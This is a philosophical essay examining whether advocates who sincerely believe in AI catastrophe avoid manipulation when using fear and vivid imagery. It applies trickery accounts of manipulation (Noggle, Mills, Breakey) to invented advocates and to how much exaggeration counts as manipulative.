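# Whether sincere belief in AI catastrophe makes emotional advocacy non-manipulative

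## The charge of manipulation and the defence from sincerity

AI catastrophe means human extinction, or the permanent loss of human control, caused by advanced artificial intelligence. Many researchers, writers and campaigners warn that it is a real possibility, and some warn that it is close. They often use emotional terms, which critics call manipulation. A common reply is that the advocates believe their own warnings. Whether this reply succeeds depends partly on what manipulation is, which philosophers dispute, and partly on what a given advocate believes, which can be more complicated than the reply implies.

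### The warnings and the complaint

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. According to The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, they claim that the big AI companies are trying to build systems smarter than humans at everything, and that success would end life on Earth. Other advocates make weaker claims. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that the people building the technology sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, also of Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10 per cent. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called that estimate "not unreasonable".

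Fear is the obvious target for critics. Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* accused the makers of an online video about generative AI of "manipulation and scare tactics". *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* concedes that many critics of AI argue levelheadedly, but objects that fear appeals and inflated threats often "crowd out reasoned deliberation". Critics also object to imagery. Yudkowsky and Soares begin their chapters with parables, about alien birds and Aztec warriors among others, and Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that they found stories and analogies where they expected evidence. The three are not neutral, since they say that their own critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world. Urgency is criticised when the predicted dates seem too near. Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic about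 current AI, found Coxon's account of the laboratories plausible but thought Coxon exaggerated what AI is likely to do soon, according to Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*.

Some advocates also reproach sceptics on moral grounds. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, calls Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable". A reviewer quoted in Book Marks' *5 Reviews You Need to Read This Week* (2025) says Yudkowsky and Soares care little whether they sound alarmist, because they think saving the world matters more than understating their case.

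Much of the criticism combines two accusations. One is that the advocates do not believe their own warnings. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) describes a wave of posts that call the warnings a "psyop", an operation to mislead the public, perhaps on behalf of the large AI companies. Donald Trump has called the AI apocalypse a "hoax" (*Are we in the AI end times?*, Salon, 2026). Showing that the advocates are sincere would answer this accusation, and there is decent evidence that they are. The Astral Codex Ten post *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* points out that the heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in equity when he left.

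The other accusation concerns method, and it can apply even if nobody is lying. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, quotes Coxon's assurance that the warning is "not a marketing stunt" and replies that talk of doom helps to sell AI, "intentional or not". The essay in Prospect describes a public "groomed" for years to react with shock, but also says that the industry now seems to believe its own myth. Sincere belief does not obviously answer these critics. To explain why it should matter, the advocate needs a view about what manipulation is.

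### Manipulation and its neighbours

A persuader tries to change what an audience believes, feels or chooses. Suppose she wants signatures on a petition against training more powerful AI models. She might use rational persuasion, arguing from test results and leaving her audience to weigh the argument. She might use coercion, making a threat so serious that nobody could reasonably expect them to hold out. Or she might lie, telling them that a laboratory has lost control of a model when she doesn't believe it has.

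The philosopher Robert Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, defines lying as asserting something one does not believe, with the intention that someone else should believe it. On this definition, whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes, not on whether it is true. If a persuader tries to convince people that a laboratory has lost control of a model, and does not believe it herself, she has lied even if the laboratory has lost control.

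Manipulation is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of Irving, who has failed to persuade Tonya with reasons and is unwilling to coerce her. He could still make her feel guilty, exaggerate the drawbacks of her plan, convince her that her friends will scorn her for it, or fix her attention on something she fears and heighten the fear. People could reasonably call any of these manipulation, though if Tonya's plan is seriously immoral, making her feel guilty about it may not be manipulative. Complaints about AI advocacy describe the same tactics.

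Irving need not lie. One of Noggle's examples is a charity that collects for a good cause without mentioning how much of the money goes on salaries and other overheads. Irving need not hide his aim either, since the target of a guilt trip usually knows what the other person wants.

It is tempting, then, to define manipulation as whatever remains once rational persuasion and coercion are out of the way. This takes in too much. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, discusses the "Daisy" advertisement from the American presidential election of 1964, which showed a small child counting flowers just before a nuclear explosion and insinuated that Barry Goldwater was likely to start a nuclear war. Writers on politics often cite it as an example of manipulation, although it is hard to find anything deceptive in its appeal to fear. But he finds it implausible to say the same of Churchill's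 wartime speeches, which set out to stir the emotions, or of government campaigns that try to frighten people out of smoking or texting at the wheel. All of these work on feelings. Some further fact has to separate the manipulative ones from the rest, and the theories of manipulation differ over what it is. (People also speak of manipulation when a party redraws electoral districts in its own favour. That works by changing the situation and not anyone's mind, so it has little bearing on speeches, books and films about AI.)

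The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the question of whether an influence is manipulative (the identification question) from the question of whether it is wrong (the evaluation question). Suppose that Tonya has hidden a bomb in a city and Irving, an interrogator, has to find it. If he plays on her guilt until she talks, he seems to have manipulated her, but he also seems to have been right to do it. For this reason, few philosophers hold that manipulation is always wrong all things considered. A more popular view is that it is wrong *pro tanto*, meaning that there is a moral reason against it, which a weightier reason can override.

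Conduct can also be wrong without being manipulative. Noggle imagines a racist who stirs up racial fears that he himself shares. On Noggle's account the man is not manipulating anyone, but his conduct may be worse than that of a manipulator who only pretends to have those fears.

An advocate accused of manipulation can therefore reply in two ways. She can admit it but argue, as Irving would, that some manipulation may be justified when everyone's life is in danger. Or she can deny that she manipulates at all. The defence from sincerity is a reply of the second kind. It doesn't depend on the size of the danger, so if it works, it works equally well for someone warning a friend about a bad restaurant.

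### The defence in three steps

Set out in full, the sincerity defence runs:

1. Influence is manipulative only if the persuader tries to move her audience toward something that she herself thinks mistaken, such as a false belief or an unwarranted fear.
2. The sincere advocate thinks that the belief, the fear and the sense of urgency she induces are all correct.
3. So the sincere advocate does not manipulate.

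The reasoning comes from Noggle (1996), which discusses Iago, advertisers and sulking friends, not AI. Noggle writes that influence is not manipulative "so long as it is sincere", even if the persuader's views are badly mistaken. Influence is sincere in this sense when it accords with what the persuader takes to be true, relevant and appropriate. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, states the definition more exactly: A manipulates R if and only if A intentionally influences R's attitudes so that they conform less closely than they otherwise would to what A considers ideal for R. The sincerity defence requires only that such an intention be necessary for manipulation, whether or not it is also sufficient.

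Noggle's best example in support of premise 1 is an emotional appeal. A speaker vividly describes starving children in Rwanda to make a listener sad enough to give their suffering the weight the speaker thinks it deserves. "Surely you have not manipulated me," Noggle writes, though he accepts that the means are non-rational. He also compares manipulation to lying. An eccentric who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat is wrong but isn't lying, and Noggle thinks it makes as little sense to accuse a sincere persuader of manipulation as to call the eccentric a liar. An advocate who frightens people about AI because she thinks they ought to be frightened seems much like the speaker in the Rwanda example.

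The conclusion follows from the two premises, provided that premise 2 covers everything the warning induces. A warning most obviously induces belief, fear and urgency, but a talk or film may also give people a picture of the danger or a particular reason to worry about it. If the advocate thinks any of these is mistaken, premise 1 no longer clears her of manipulation.

Philosophers disagree about premise 1, which is a general claim about manipulation. Some think influence becomes manipulative by bypassing or impairing the audience's reasoning. Others think pressure can be enough, or carelessness about whether one's method shows people the reasons they have. Even among those who regard manipulation as a kind of trickery, some judge the trick by the facts and not by the persuader's opinion of them. Werner argues that Noggle's definition gives implausible results because it takes no account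 of whether the persuader's ideas about what is good for other people have any validity.

Premise 2, by contrast, describes one person's state of mind, so it can be true of one advocate and false of another. Some people assert a version of it outright. For example, a commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion under *A request to keep pessimistic AI posts actionable* writes that if people in the AI industry are imposing outrageous risks on everyone, moral outrage is "a perfectly appropriate response". Coxon vouches only that the people building AI think it could kill everyone, and someone can think that without having any view about how frightened the public should be.

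Premise 2 is often hard for outsiders to check, as Noggle admits. Suppose Smith makes Jones angry. To judge whether Smith acted manipulatively, an outsider has to know how angry Smith thinks Jones ought to be, how angry he thinks Jones already is, and what effect he expected his words to have. The same holds for fear of AI. Checking is harder still when the persuader is an organisation, because dozens of people may work on a single campaign advertisement. In a later article, Noggle asks whether the attitudes that count are everyone's, the majority's, or those of whoever made the final decision.

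### Six invented advocates

Invented examples remove any doubt about what an advocate believes. Six hypothetical speakers at a series of public meetings are collecting signatures for the petition against more powerful AI models. All six believe that AI catastrophe is a serious danger and want to prevent it. They differ in their methods and in how their beliefs relate to what they say and show.

- Ana describes vividly how an AI system could escape human control and what would then happen to the people in the room. She believes the danger is as she describes it. She is as afraid as she looks, and thinks that anyone who understood the danger would be afraid too.
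- Ben puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent. This is not an eccentric figure: Astral Codex Ten cites a survey in which over half of the AI researchers gave at least that chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. In front of an audience, however, Ben speaks as if catastrophe were certain.
- Cleo expects that the danger will come from software that people depend on and can no longer correct. Her slides show armed robots walking through a burning city. She thinks this a misleading picture of the danger, and she uses it because audiences remember it.
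- Finn is as convinced as Ana and just as frightened. He is also wrong. The argument that won him over contains an error which he could have found in an afternoon, and he never checked. (His being wrong is a stipulation, and no evidence about whether real warnings are wrong.)
- Dan uses whatever moves people. He tries out messages on small groups and keeps the one that brings in the most signatures. Sometimes that is a fair summary of the research and sometimes it is a photograph of a crying child. He does not ask whether either gives anyone a good reason to sign.
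- Eva believes everything she says about the danger, and she shames those who hesitate. She asks them what they will tell their children, and lets them know that the neighbours will hear who refused to sign. She may think that they deserve the shame, or only that shame works.

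## Trickery accounts of manipulation

The sincerity defence takes its first premise from philosophers who regard manipulation as a kind of trickery. A liar tricks people into believing something false. On a trickery account, a manipulator can also trick them into other faulty states of mind, such as an emotion that does not suit the situation, a desire that conflicts with their own judgement, or a bad reason for doing something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an early version appears in a 1980 paper by Vance Kasten, who included cases of misleading people into feeling guilty. The sincerity defence relies on a feature of later versions by Claudia Mills and Robert Noggle, in which what counts as faulty depends on the persuader's own opinion.

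### Bad reasons and causal levers

Mills's definition comes from *Politics and Manipulation* (1995), in a passage that Noggle quotes in his 2021 article. She writes that a manipulator tries to change someone's beliefs and desires by offering "bad reasons, disguised as good, or faulty arguments, disguised as sound". She adds the condition that the manipulator knows the reasons are bad and the arguments faulty.

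Suppose a persuader tells a meeting that an AI model has passed a law exam, and invites the audience to conclude that it will soon escape human control. If she knows that the exam result is no evidence of this, she manipulates them by Mills's definition, even though the model did pass. If she sincerely believes it is strong evidence, she is only arguing badly.

Mills also says that manipulators regard reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". They use a reason to get somebody to accept a conclusion, whether or not it supports that conclusion, and a bad reason may work better than a good one. This description is a little broader than the definition, which requires the manipulator to *know* that the reasons are bad. Dan, who uses whichever message brings in the most signatures, treats reasons as levers, but it is not obvious that he knows they are bad, because he has never asked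 himself whether they are good or bad.

Mills's definition also has trouble with influence that involves no reasons at all. In *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, Anne Barnhill imagines someone who bakes cookies before showing a house, knowing the smell will make buyers more inclined to make an offer. Barnhill thinks this is manipulation, but the seller hasn't offered the smell as a reason, good or bad, to buy the house. Noggle makes the same complaint about the manipulation of desires and emotions, which frustrates the victim partly because the manipulator has stopped offering reasons.

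### Levers and their ideal settings

Noggle's 1996 paper therefore starts from more varied examples, including a swindle, a sulk and the temptation of Christ. He pictures a person as having three psychological levers, for belief, desire and emotion. Each lever has an ideal setting, and acting manipulatively means trying to move a lever further from that setting. The metaphor resembles Mills's, except that her levers are the reasons a manipulator uses rather than the states of mind a manipulator tries to change.

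The "ideals" are modest. A belief should be true, and it should get attention when, and only when, it is relevant to the situation. Because of the second ideal, Noggle can count as manipulation many kinds of deception that involve no false statement. Someone can draw attention to a true but irrelevant fact, or mention so many irrelevant facts that the relevant ones go unnoticed. Deliberately leaving out a relevant fact also violates this ideal, as does creating an impression through images, loaded words or tone of voice.

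For desires, the ideal is that people should want most what they believe they have most reason to do. Temptation works against this ideal, as when Satan reminds the fasting Christ that he could turn stones into bread but doesn't try to convince him that eating would be right. Conditioning can too. In a story that Noggle repeats, the psychologist B. F. Skinner's students paid attention only when he stepped towards the door, until he was lecturing from the hallway. If the story is true, Skinner came to want to move without believing he had a reason to.

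Emotions should rest on true beliefs and also fit the situation. In one of Noggle's examples, Mary has to cancel a picnic, and Paul, who dislikes her, tries to make Peter angry about it when only regret is appropriate. This is manipulative even if Peter believes nothing false about the picnic.

Noggle suggests, as a general guide, that negative emotions such as fear are appropriate when someone wants something to be true and believes it is false or unlikely. Read literally, this would make it inappropriate to fear a 10 per cent chance of disaster, since the person thinks she will probably escape. People reasonably fear such things, so the guide is too strict, but it usefully connects fear to beliefs and wants that people can examine.

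Emotions also direct attention. Noggle borrows this idea from the philosopher Ronald DeSousa, who argues that an emotion limits what information people take into account and which inferences they draw. Fear, for example, makes a person notice the tornado coming towards her. When emotions work properly, they make things stand out to the degree that they matter, but they can also make the wrong thing stand out. Say Jill is worried about losing her job, and her partner Jack reminds her of it while they are discussing whose family to visit for the holidays, hoping that anxiety will make her give in. Jill's worry may be reasonable, but it has nothing to do with whose family they should visit.

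Iago, in Shakespeare's *Othello*, combines several of these methods, and writers on trickery accounts use him as a model manipulator. He wants Othello to believe that his wife Desdemona has been unfaithful. His hints lead Othello to see evidence in things he would normally have ignored, such as a misplaced handkerchief. Iago then draws Othello's attention to beliefs he already holds that support the suspicion, although Iago knows they are false. Othello becomes jealous, then enraged, and kills Desdemona.

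Jealousy might well have been appropriate for Othello if Desdemona had been unfaithful. His jealousy is faulty because she is faithful, as Iago knows. A second Iago could say the same things in the same tone because he sincerely believed them, and Othello would end up with the same false belief and misplaced jealousy. Whether this second Iago is a manipulator depends on who decides what the ideal settings are.

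### Whose ideals count

Noggle considers an objective standard, under which a belief is faulty if it is false or goes against the evidence, and an emotion is faulty if it doesn't suit the situation, whatever the persuader thinks. He does not find this standard promising, because nobody has a procedure for working out which information is relevant to a situation. Reasonable people also disagree about whether an occasion calls for anger or annoyance, hope or worry, and he doubts that there is an objective answer.

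This argument is fairly weak by itself. A question can be hard to settle and still have an answer, and some of the questions that bear on fear of AI, such as how likely a catastrophe is, are clearly factual. Werner observes that Noggle seems open to the idea that only some of the standards are objective but never discusses such an account, perhaps because it would be more complicated.

Another possibility is to judge by the audience's own standards, so that a persuader manipulates people by moving them away from what they themselves consider ideal. This gives odd results for Ana's speech at the meeting. She would be manipulating a listener who arrived convinced that it is silly to fear software, but not one who already thought he ought to be more worried, and she couldn't know which listener was which.

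Noggle prefers a persuader-relative standard, on which manipulation depends on what the persuader thinks would be true, relevant and appropriate for the other person. He gives two arguments for it.

The more important argument is a parallel with lying. Lying depends on what the speaker believes, and Noggle thinks manipulation by direct statement should too. If it depended on the facts instead, someone could manipulate just by saying something she mistakenly believed to be true and relevant, while a liar who happened to be right would not be manipulating. Noggle finds both results counterintuitive. He argues that if the persuader's beliefs set the standard for direct statements, symmetry suggests they should also set it for red herrings, temptations and appeals to emotion.

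The first half of this argument is stronger than the second. It seems wrong to call someone a manipulator just for saying something false that she believes. Symmetry suggests extending this rule to emotional appeals, but doesn't show that it applies there. Someone could accept the rule for assertions and still think that a person who terrifies children over nothing has manipulated them, even if he finds their terror reasonable.

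The other argument is that people should be able to tell when they are acting manipulatively. A persuader may not know what her audience considers ideal, and she may be mistaken about the facts, but she knows what she herself thinks. Noggle sees little sense in forbidding an action that people cannot recognise when they perform it. This argument counts against both the objective standard and the audience's. It is less decisive than it seems, though, because a rule can require people to find out things they don't yet know, as drivers have to find out the speed limit.

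Werner points out that the persuader-relative standard is compatible with there being a fact about how frightened people should be. Noggle claims only that nobody needs to establish that fact to say whether a particular speaker is manipulating.

### The sincerity clause

Noggle accepts that, under the clause "so long as it is sincere", even a persuader with a "culpably false view" of what is ideal for others is not manipulating them. The word "culpably" makes this a strong claim, because it covers people whose mistake is their own fault as well as those who have had bad luck with the evidence.

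On Noggle's account, the sincere racist is not manipulating his listeners, because he is trying to move them towards what he wrongly takes to be their ideal condition. Noggle does not excuse him, since he thinks some beliefs are so indefensible and pernicious that merely having them can be highly immoral.

Noggle applies the same reasoning to less serious cases. A child who sulks to get attention often believes that she is entitled to it, because she has an inflated idea of her own importance. He calls this selfishness rather than manipulation. The philosopher Gillian Brock raised the case of an advertiser who uses non-rational methods but sincerely believes in what he is selling. Noggle concludes that this advertiser is not manipulative either, though he admits that some people find this counterintuitive and says he is tempted to add "if any such there be".

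So Noggle saw what his account implied and did not treat the implications as problems to explain away. But other philosophers, including Werner and Jason Hanna, have used sincere racists as evidence against the persuader-relative standard.

### The verdict on Ana

On Noggle's account, Ana acts manipulatively only if she tries to move her audience's beliefs, attention, emotions or motives away from what she thinks they should be. She wants her audience to believe that the danger is real, and she believes it herself. She directs their attention to their own deaths, which she considers about as relevant a fact as there could be. She wants them to be afraid, and thinks that anyone who understood the situation would be. She wants them to sign the petition because they have come to think that they should. So as long as she does not deliberately leave out anything she thinks they need to know, she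 does not act manipulatively.

This verdict doesn't depend on whether she is right. It also applies to Finn, who never checked the argument that convinced him, if he speaks in the same way.

It also doesn't matter that Ana's speech is frightening. On this account, fear can be faulty because it rests on a false belief, is less suitable than another emotion, or draws attention to something irrelevant. It can also be faulty because it is too weak. If Ana thinks her listeners are less afraid than they should be, then in her view frightening them improves their condition, much as a shout does for someone who hasn't noticed the tornado.

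For the same reason, a persuader can manipulate people by calming them down. Suppose a company spokesman at the meeting privately shares Ana's fears. He makes a few friendly jokes about killer robots, and the audience relaxes. He has told no lies and frightened nobody, but on Noggle's account he is the manipulator, because he has moved the audience away from the emotion he himself considers appropriate. Critics who treat scare tactics as manipulative in themselves would say the manipulator is Ana.

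Ana also does fairly well on a more demanding test. Noggle's 2021 article describes the political theorist Keith Dowding's conditions for ensuring that persuasion is neither coercive nor manipulative. The persuader must offer the reasons that convinced her, express only genuine emotions, and arouse emotion in her audience only by means of what aroused it in her. Ana meets these conditions, provided that the prospect she describes is what frightened her. But Dowding also requires her to be willing to change her mind, and to be trying either to learn the truth together with her audience or to reach a real agreement with them. People who collect signatures do not always have this attitude. Failing this condition wouldn't prove that Ana manipulates, since Dowding presents his conditions as sufficient for avoiding manipulation and doesn't claim that they are necessary.

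Profit is no proof of manipulation either. Dunstan (2023), in *Manipulation and Influence*, lists among possible cases of manipulation a television minister who has preached for ten years that the end is near, while advertising emergency rations, shelters and weapons on the same programme. She is now quite wealthy. On Noggle's account her wealth is a reason to doubt that she believes what she preaches. If she does believe it, and thinks that her flock needs the rations, she isn't manipulating them. The complaint that talk of doom helps to sell AI would have to work in the same way, as evidence about what the speakers believe. (Dunstan himself wants to widen the trickery account to include "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for talk by someone who does not care whether it is true. Ana does care, so this extension would not affect her.)

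Ana may still be open to other criticisms. Noggle mentions that someone who offers sincere counsel may be pushy or cruel, or may fail to respect the other person's right to reject it, but he regards these faults as separate from manipulation. Some philosophers would call part of this behaviour manipulation, since people commonly regard nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail as manipulative, and these do not seem to involve a trick.

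### What speaks for the account

Noggle's account is attractive mainly because it can distinguish between two uses of the same technique. Conditioning is therapy when a psychologist uses it to make a patient want what the patient already believes he has reason to want, but it is manipulation when someone uses it to give him a desire that goes against his own judgement. If we defined manipulation by a list of forbidden techniques, we would have to condemn both uses or allow both.

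Barnhill tests the account on pairs of this kind. In one story, Mike repeatedly tells his daughter Janice that her parents will be sick with fear if she takes a holiday in Brazil, though his real objection is the expense. In the other, Janice has embezzled money from her employer, and Mike repeatedly tells her that it was wrong and that she should return it. She feels guilty both times and does what he wants. Barnhill considers only the first Mike a manipulator, because only he causes guilt that he himself thinks excessive. She does find the account too broad in other ways, and adds that manipulation typically works against the victim's self-interest. This makes no difference to Ana, because in this paper Barnhill keeps the persuader's ideals as the standard, and her extra conditions can only reduce the number of people who count as manipulators.

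Barnhill also uses the account to explain why people argue about whether sad films are manipulative. Viewers who call a film manipulative think it makes people sadder than the events deserve, while those who defend it think the sadness is about right. People who consider the danger from AI small likewise seem quicker to complain that frightening talks about it are manipulative. But this explanation fits the persuader-relative standard rather badly. If that standard is correct, viewers should be arguing about how much sadness the *director* thought appropriate, but in practice they argue about how much is appropriate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barnhill has since suggested that ordinary usage is inconsistent on this point.

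The account also treats honest error as a mistake rather than as manipulation. Noggle says that racism calls for refutation and education, and he would presumably say the same about a sincere but exaggerated fear of AI. Someone who thinks Ana is wrong then has to show where her reasoning fails, rather than dismiss her as a manipulator. Likewise, a sceptic who sincerely plays down the danger is not manipulating anyone, even if he is disastrously mistaken.

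Finally, the account briefly explains what is wrong with manipulation. People deciding what to do aim to have true and relevant beliefs and to act on their conclusions, and their emotions attach them to what they care about. A manipulator tries to frustrate these aims, and so treats the other person as less than a person. Noggle counts the simplicity of this explanation in favour of his definition.

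Noggle does not think this wrong always outweighs everything else. In a footnote he considers someone who deliberately puts another person into a faulty state of mind as a step towards a better one, perhaps because there is no other way to get her there. He still calls this manipulation, but he thinks it may sometimes be permissible, depending on how much the final state matters and how faulty the intermediate one is.

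## What a persuader must be sincere about

Noggle's footnote about faulty steps towards a better state of mind describes a familiar sort of advocate. She is sure the danger is real and wants other people to see it, but she doesn't believe everything she says and shows to convince them. People who use the sincerity defence tend to overlook this kind of advocate. They point out that an advocate believes her warning, which answers the charge of fraud, and then treat premise 2 as established.

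Premise 2 requires sincerity about the means as well as the conclusion. An advocate is sincere about the conclusion if she believes the claim she wants her audience to accept. She is sincere about the means if she also thinks each belief, feeling, focus of attention and reason she induces along the way is correct or fitting. A father who tells his son that a single cigarette will kill him is sincere about the conclusion, since he thinks the boy shouldn't smoke, but he doesn't think one cigarette is fatal. On a trickery account, he has manipulated his son, and lied to him as well, though perhaps forgivably.

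In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, Breakey (2023) describes a subtler case, which he calls "rational manipulation". A persuader argues for a thesis she believes is true and well supported, but deliberately withholds a fact that her listener might take as important evidence against it, because she thinks he would be wrong to take it that way. The listener has no compelling reason to expect her to withhold it. Breakey thinks she wrongs the listener by deciding for him which facts he can consider, even though she believes her conclusion and everything she says may be true.

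A trickery theorist could disagree with Breakey about that case. Ben and Cleo are easier to judge because they induce states of mind that they themselves think are mistaken.

### Degree of confidence

Ben thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, and that this is more than enough reason to stop training more powerful models. He is therefore sincere when he calls the danger serious and when he asks for signatures. But he speaks as if catastrophe were certain, which he does not believe. A listener who believes him ends up with a belief that is faulty by Ben's own standard.

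A persuader must be sincere about how likely she thinks catastrophe is, which the word "believe" makes easy to miss. Someone who gives catastrophe a 10 per cent chance and someone who gives it 95 per cent can both say they believe in the danger, and the sincerity defence sounds equally good for both. But if both announce that everyone will die, only the second is reporting what she thinks.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, exaggeration probably works best when the target wrongly thinks the manipulator is trying to give objective advice. Ben relies on a similar assumption. His certainty impresses people because they take it to be the considered opinion of someone who has studied the matter.

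Ben might reply that audiences discount whatever campaigners tell them. If he said 10 per cent, they would hear 1 per cent, so he says "certain", hoping they will end up at about 10. This reply has some force because, on Noggle's account, manipulation depends on the state of mind the speaker is trying to produce rather than on the words used. If Ben has judged the discount correctly, his listeners will estimate the danger as he thinks they should. However, they will still have a false belief about Ben, and it will be part of their reason for being worried. He has also asserted something he doesn't believe to get them to believe at least some of it, which is close to lying even if nobody takes him at his word.

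Cleo has no trouble here. She can show her slides and give the audience exactly the probability that she accepts.

### How much exaggeration is too much

Ben exaggerates grossly, but many exaggerations are slight, and Noggle's definition is unclear about those, as an invented example shows. An advocate's credence in AI catastrophe (the probability she gives it) is 0.10, and she believes her audience's is 0.02. She can choose between two messages that both overstate the danger. The mild one would raise the audience's credence to 0.15 and the strong one to 0.40.

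Before she speaks, the audience's credence is 0.08 away from the one she thinks is correct. The mild message would reduce that gap to 0.05, and the strong one would increase it to 0.30.

Werner's statement of Noggle's definition compares people's attitudes with what they "otherwise would" have been. On this comparative reading, only the strong message is manipulative. The mild one leaves the audience with a credence that she thinks is too high, but that is closer to her own than the one they started with. She could raise their credence as far as 0.18 without manipulating them, because it would then be as far above her own as it was below it at the start.

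On a stricter reading, she must not aim at any state she thinks wrong, whatever state the audience started in, so both messages are manipulative. Noggle's wording partly supports each reading. His metaphor of moving a lever further from its ideal setting is comparative, which fits the looser reading. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a sentence from the same 1996 paper that defines manipulative action as the attempt to get beliefs, desires or emotions "to fall short of these ideals". A later definition, which Noggle quotes in his 2021 article, refers to getting someone "to adopt any faulty mental state", without mentioning the person's earlier state.

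The comparative reading has the awkward consequence that an advocate may exaggerate more the surer she is and the more ignorant she thinks her audience is. If her credence were 0.50 and the audience's were still 0.02, she could push them to 0.98 before she counted as manipulating them. On this reading, someone can also deliberately lie about the odds without manipulating anyone, provided the lie leaves people slightly better informed than silence would have.

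The strict reading seems too harsh in a different case. Suppose the advocate expects that her audience will go no higher than 0.06 today, whatever she says, and settles for that. She is aiming at a credence she thinks is too low, but nobody would call this manipulation, and teachers do it all the time. If her listeners went on to reach 0.10 by themselves, she would be delighted, whereas the advocate with the mild message, who wanted 0.15, would have lost part of the effect she was working for. The strict reading is more plausible if it forbids only the second kind of aim, where the persuader wants people to have the mistaken belief rather than merely tolerating it.

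Another difficulty for the comparative reading is what to compare the message with. "Otherwise" most naturally means "if she had said nothing". But she could also have given an honest talk, and it seems fair to ask how the audience would have fared with that. The answer depends on how well the honest talk would have worked:

| What the advocate could have done instead | Audience's credence | Distance from 0.10 | Mild message (0.15) | Strong message (0.40) |
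|---|---|---|---|---|
| Said nothing | 0.02 | 0.08 | not manipulative | manipulative |
| Given an honest talk that hardly moved them | 0.03 | 0.07 | not manipulative | manipulative |
| Given an honest talk that convinced them | 0.09 | 0.01 | manipulative | manipulative |

If an honest talk would have brought the audience to 0.10, any overstatement would leave them worse off, and the comparative reading has the same result as the strict one. If an honest talk would have achieved almost nothing, the advocate may exaggerate nearly as much as before. Exaggerators often excuse themselves this way, saying that nobody listens to the plain version. But they have to be right about that, or at least believe it, and it is convenient to believe. Silence isn't a fixed baseline either, because if Ana is the next speaker, the audience would have heard an honest warning anyway.

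The distances also depend on the scale used to measure them. The illustration subtracts one probability from another, but people also think about risk in odds. A credence of 0.02 means odds of 49 to 1 against, and 0.10 means 9 to 1 against, which is about 5.4 times shorter. Moving the audience the same distance again, past 0.10, would bring them to 0.18 by subtraction but to about 0.38 by odds. A message that brought them to 0.35 would therefore be manipulative if the advocate measures by subtraction and acceptable if she measures by odds. Noggle gives no scale, and it would be surprising if the line between honest warning and manipulation depended on one. This is another reason to prefer the strict reading, which needs no measurements.

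Neither reading helps Ben if people simply believe him. Their estimate would rise from 0.02 to almost 1, and its distance from his own would grow from 0.08 to nearly 0.90.

### The kind and strength of the fear

An advocate can be accurate about the odds of catastrophe and still make people feel an emotion that she thinks is too strong, too weak, or the wrong one.

Ben could argue that his listeners' fear is about right, because one chance in ten that everyone will die may warrant as much fear as most people can feel. But for Noggle an emotion should also rest on true beliefs, and this fear rests on a certainty that Ben doesn't share. The fear may also turn into despair. People who think disaster is certain have grounds for that, but a one-in-ten chance is grounds for alarm and a good deal of hope. Ben doesn't think despair is called for, and it may get him fewer signatures. If he foresees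 it and aims at it, he is manipulating his audience's emotions as well as their beliefs.

The problem in Cleo's case is the object of the fear. Armed robots in a burning city are enemies, and people who see them may feel the dread and hatred that enemies arouse. The danger she expects comes from software that people can no longer correct, and it involves no enemy of that kind. She may think that wariness suits this danger better than horror, or that horror is fine as long as it is directed at the right thing.

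Cleo's best defence draws on a distinction in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats* (Agar and Vilaça, 2025). The paper calls new evidence about a threat an intrinsic cause of greater worry, and anything else that makes people worry more an extrinsic cause. Its example of an extrinsic cause is a film with attractive actors that makes people more worried about climate change without telling them anything new. If people had been worrying too little, the film might bring their worry closer to a fitting level. Cleo can say the same of her slides. They contain no evidence, but Noggle's speaker on the starving children didn't need any either.

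But a director who believed in the danger would presumably fill the climate film with the kinds of floods and fires he expects, whereas Cleo's slides show something she doesn't expect. Her audience may worry the right amount but about the wrong thing, and that can misdirect their efforts. Someone who leaves the meeting afraid of armed robots might campaign against military drones while handing over more and more of his affairs to software he can't correct.

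Agar and Vilaça make a related complaint that superintelligent AI is a "charismatic" threat, like Skynet, the computer system in the *Terminator* films that tries to exterminate humanity. They borrow the psychologist Elke Weber's idea that people have a "finite pool of worry", so worrying more about one threat means worrying less about others. They suspect that people worry too much about Skynet and therefore too little about climate change. This is conjecture, because they don't estimate how much worry superintelligent AI deserves. Cleo thinks it deserves a great deal. But if worry is limited, she also has a reason not to want people worrying about robots, since that would leave less worry for the AI danger she believes in.

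### What the audience notices and what it misses

A speech can direct attention badly even if every sentence in it is true. Ben doesn't mention that he thinks humanity will probably survive. He can't call this irrelevant, because it is a large part of his view. He leaves it out because he expects that people who heard it would relax and not sign, and he thinks they would be wrong to. His silence therefore resembles Breakey's rational manipulation, except that the fact he hides is his own opinion, and he also asserts the opposite.

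In a harder case, suppose Ana knows that a well-known researcher once predicted an AI disaster by a date that has now passed. She thinks the failed prediction has no bearing on the present danger, but expects some of her audience would give it too much weight, so she doesn't mention it. By Noggle's persuader-relative standard, she has done nothing manipulative, because she is directing their attention where she thinks it belongs. Breakey would say she may still have manipulated them. He objects that they haven't agreed to this treatment, and that people are entitled to reach their own conclusions from whatever they consider relevant.

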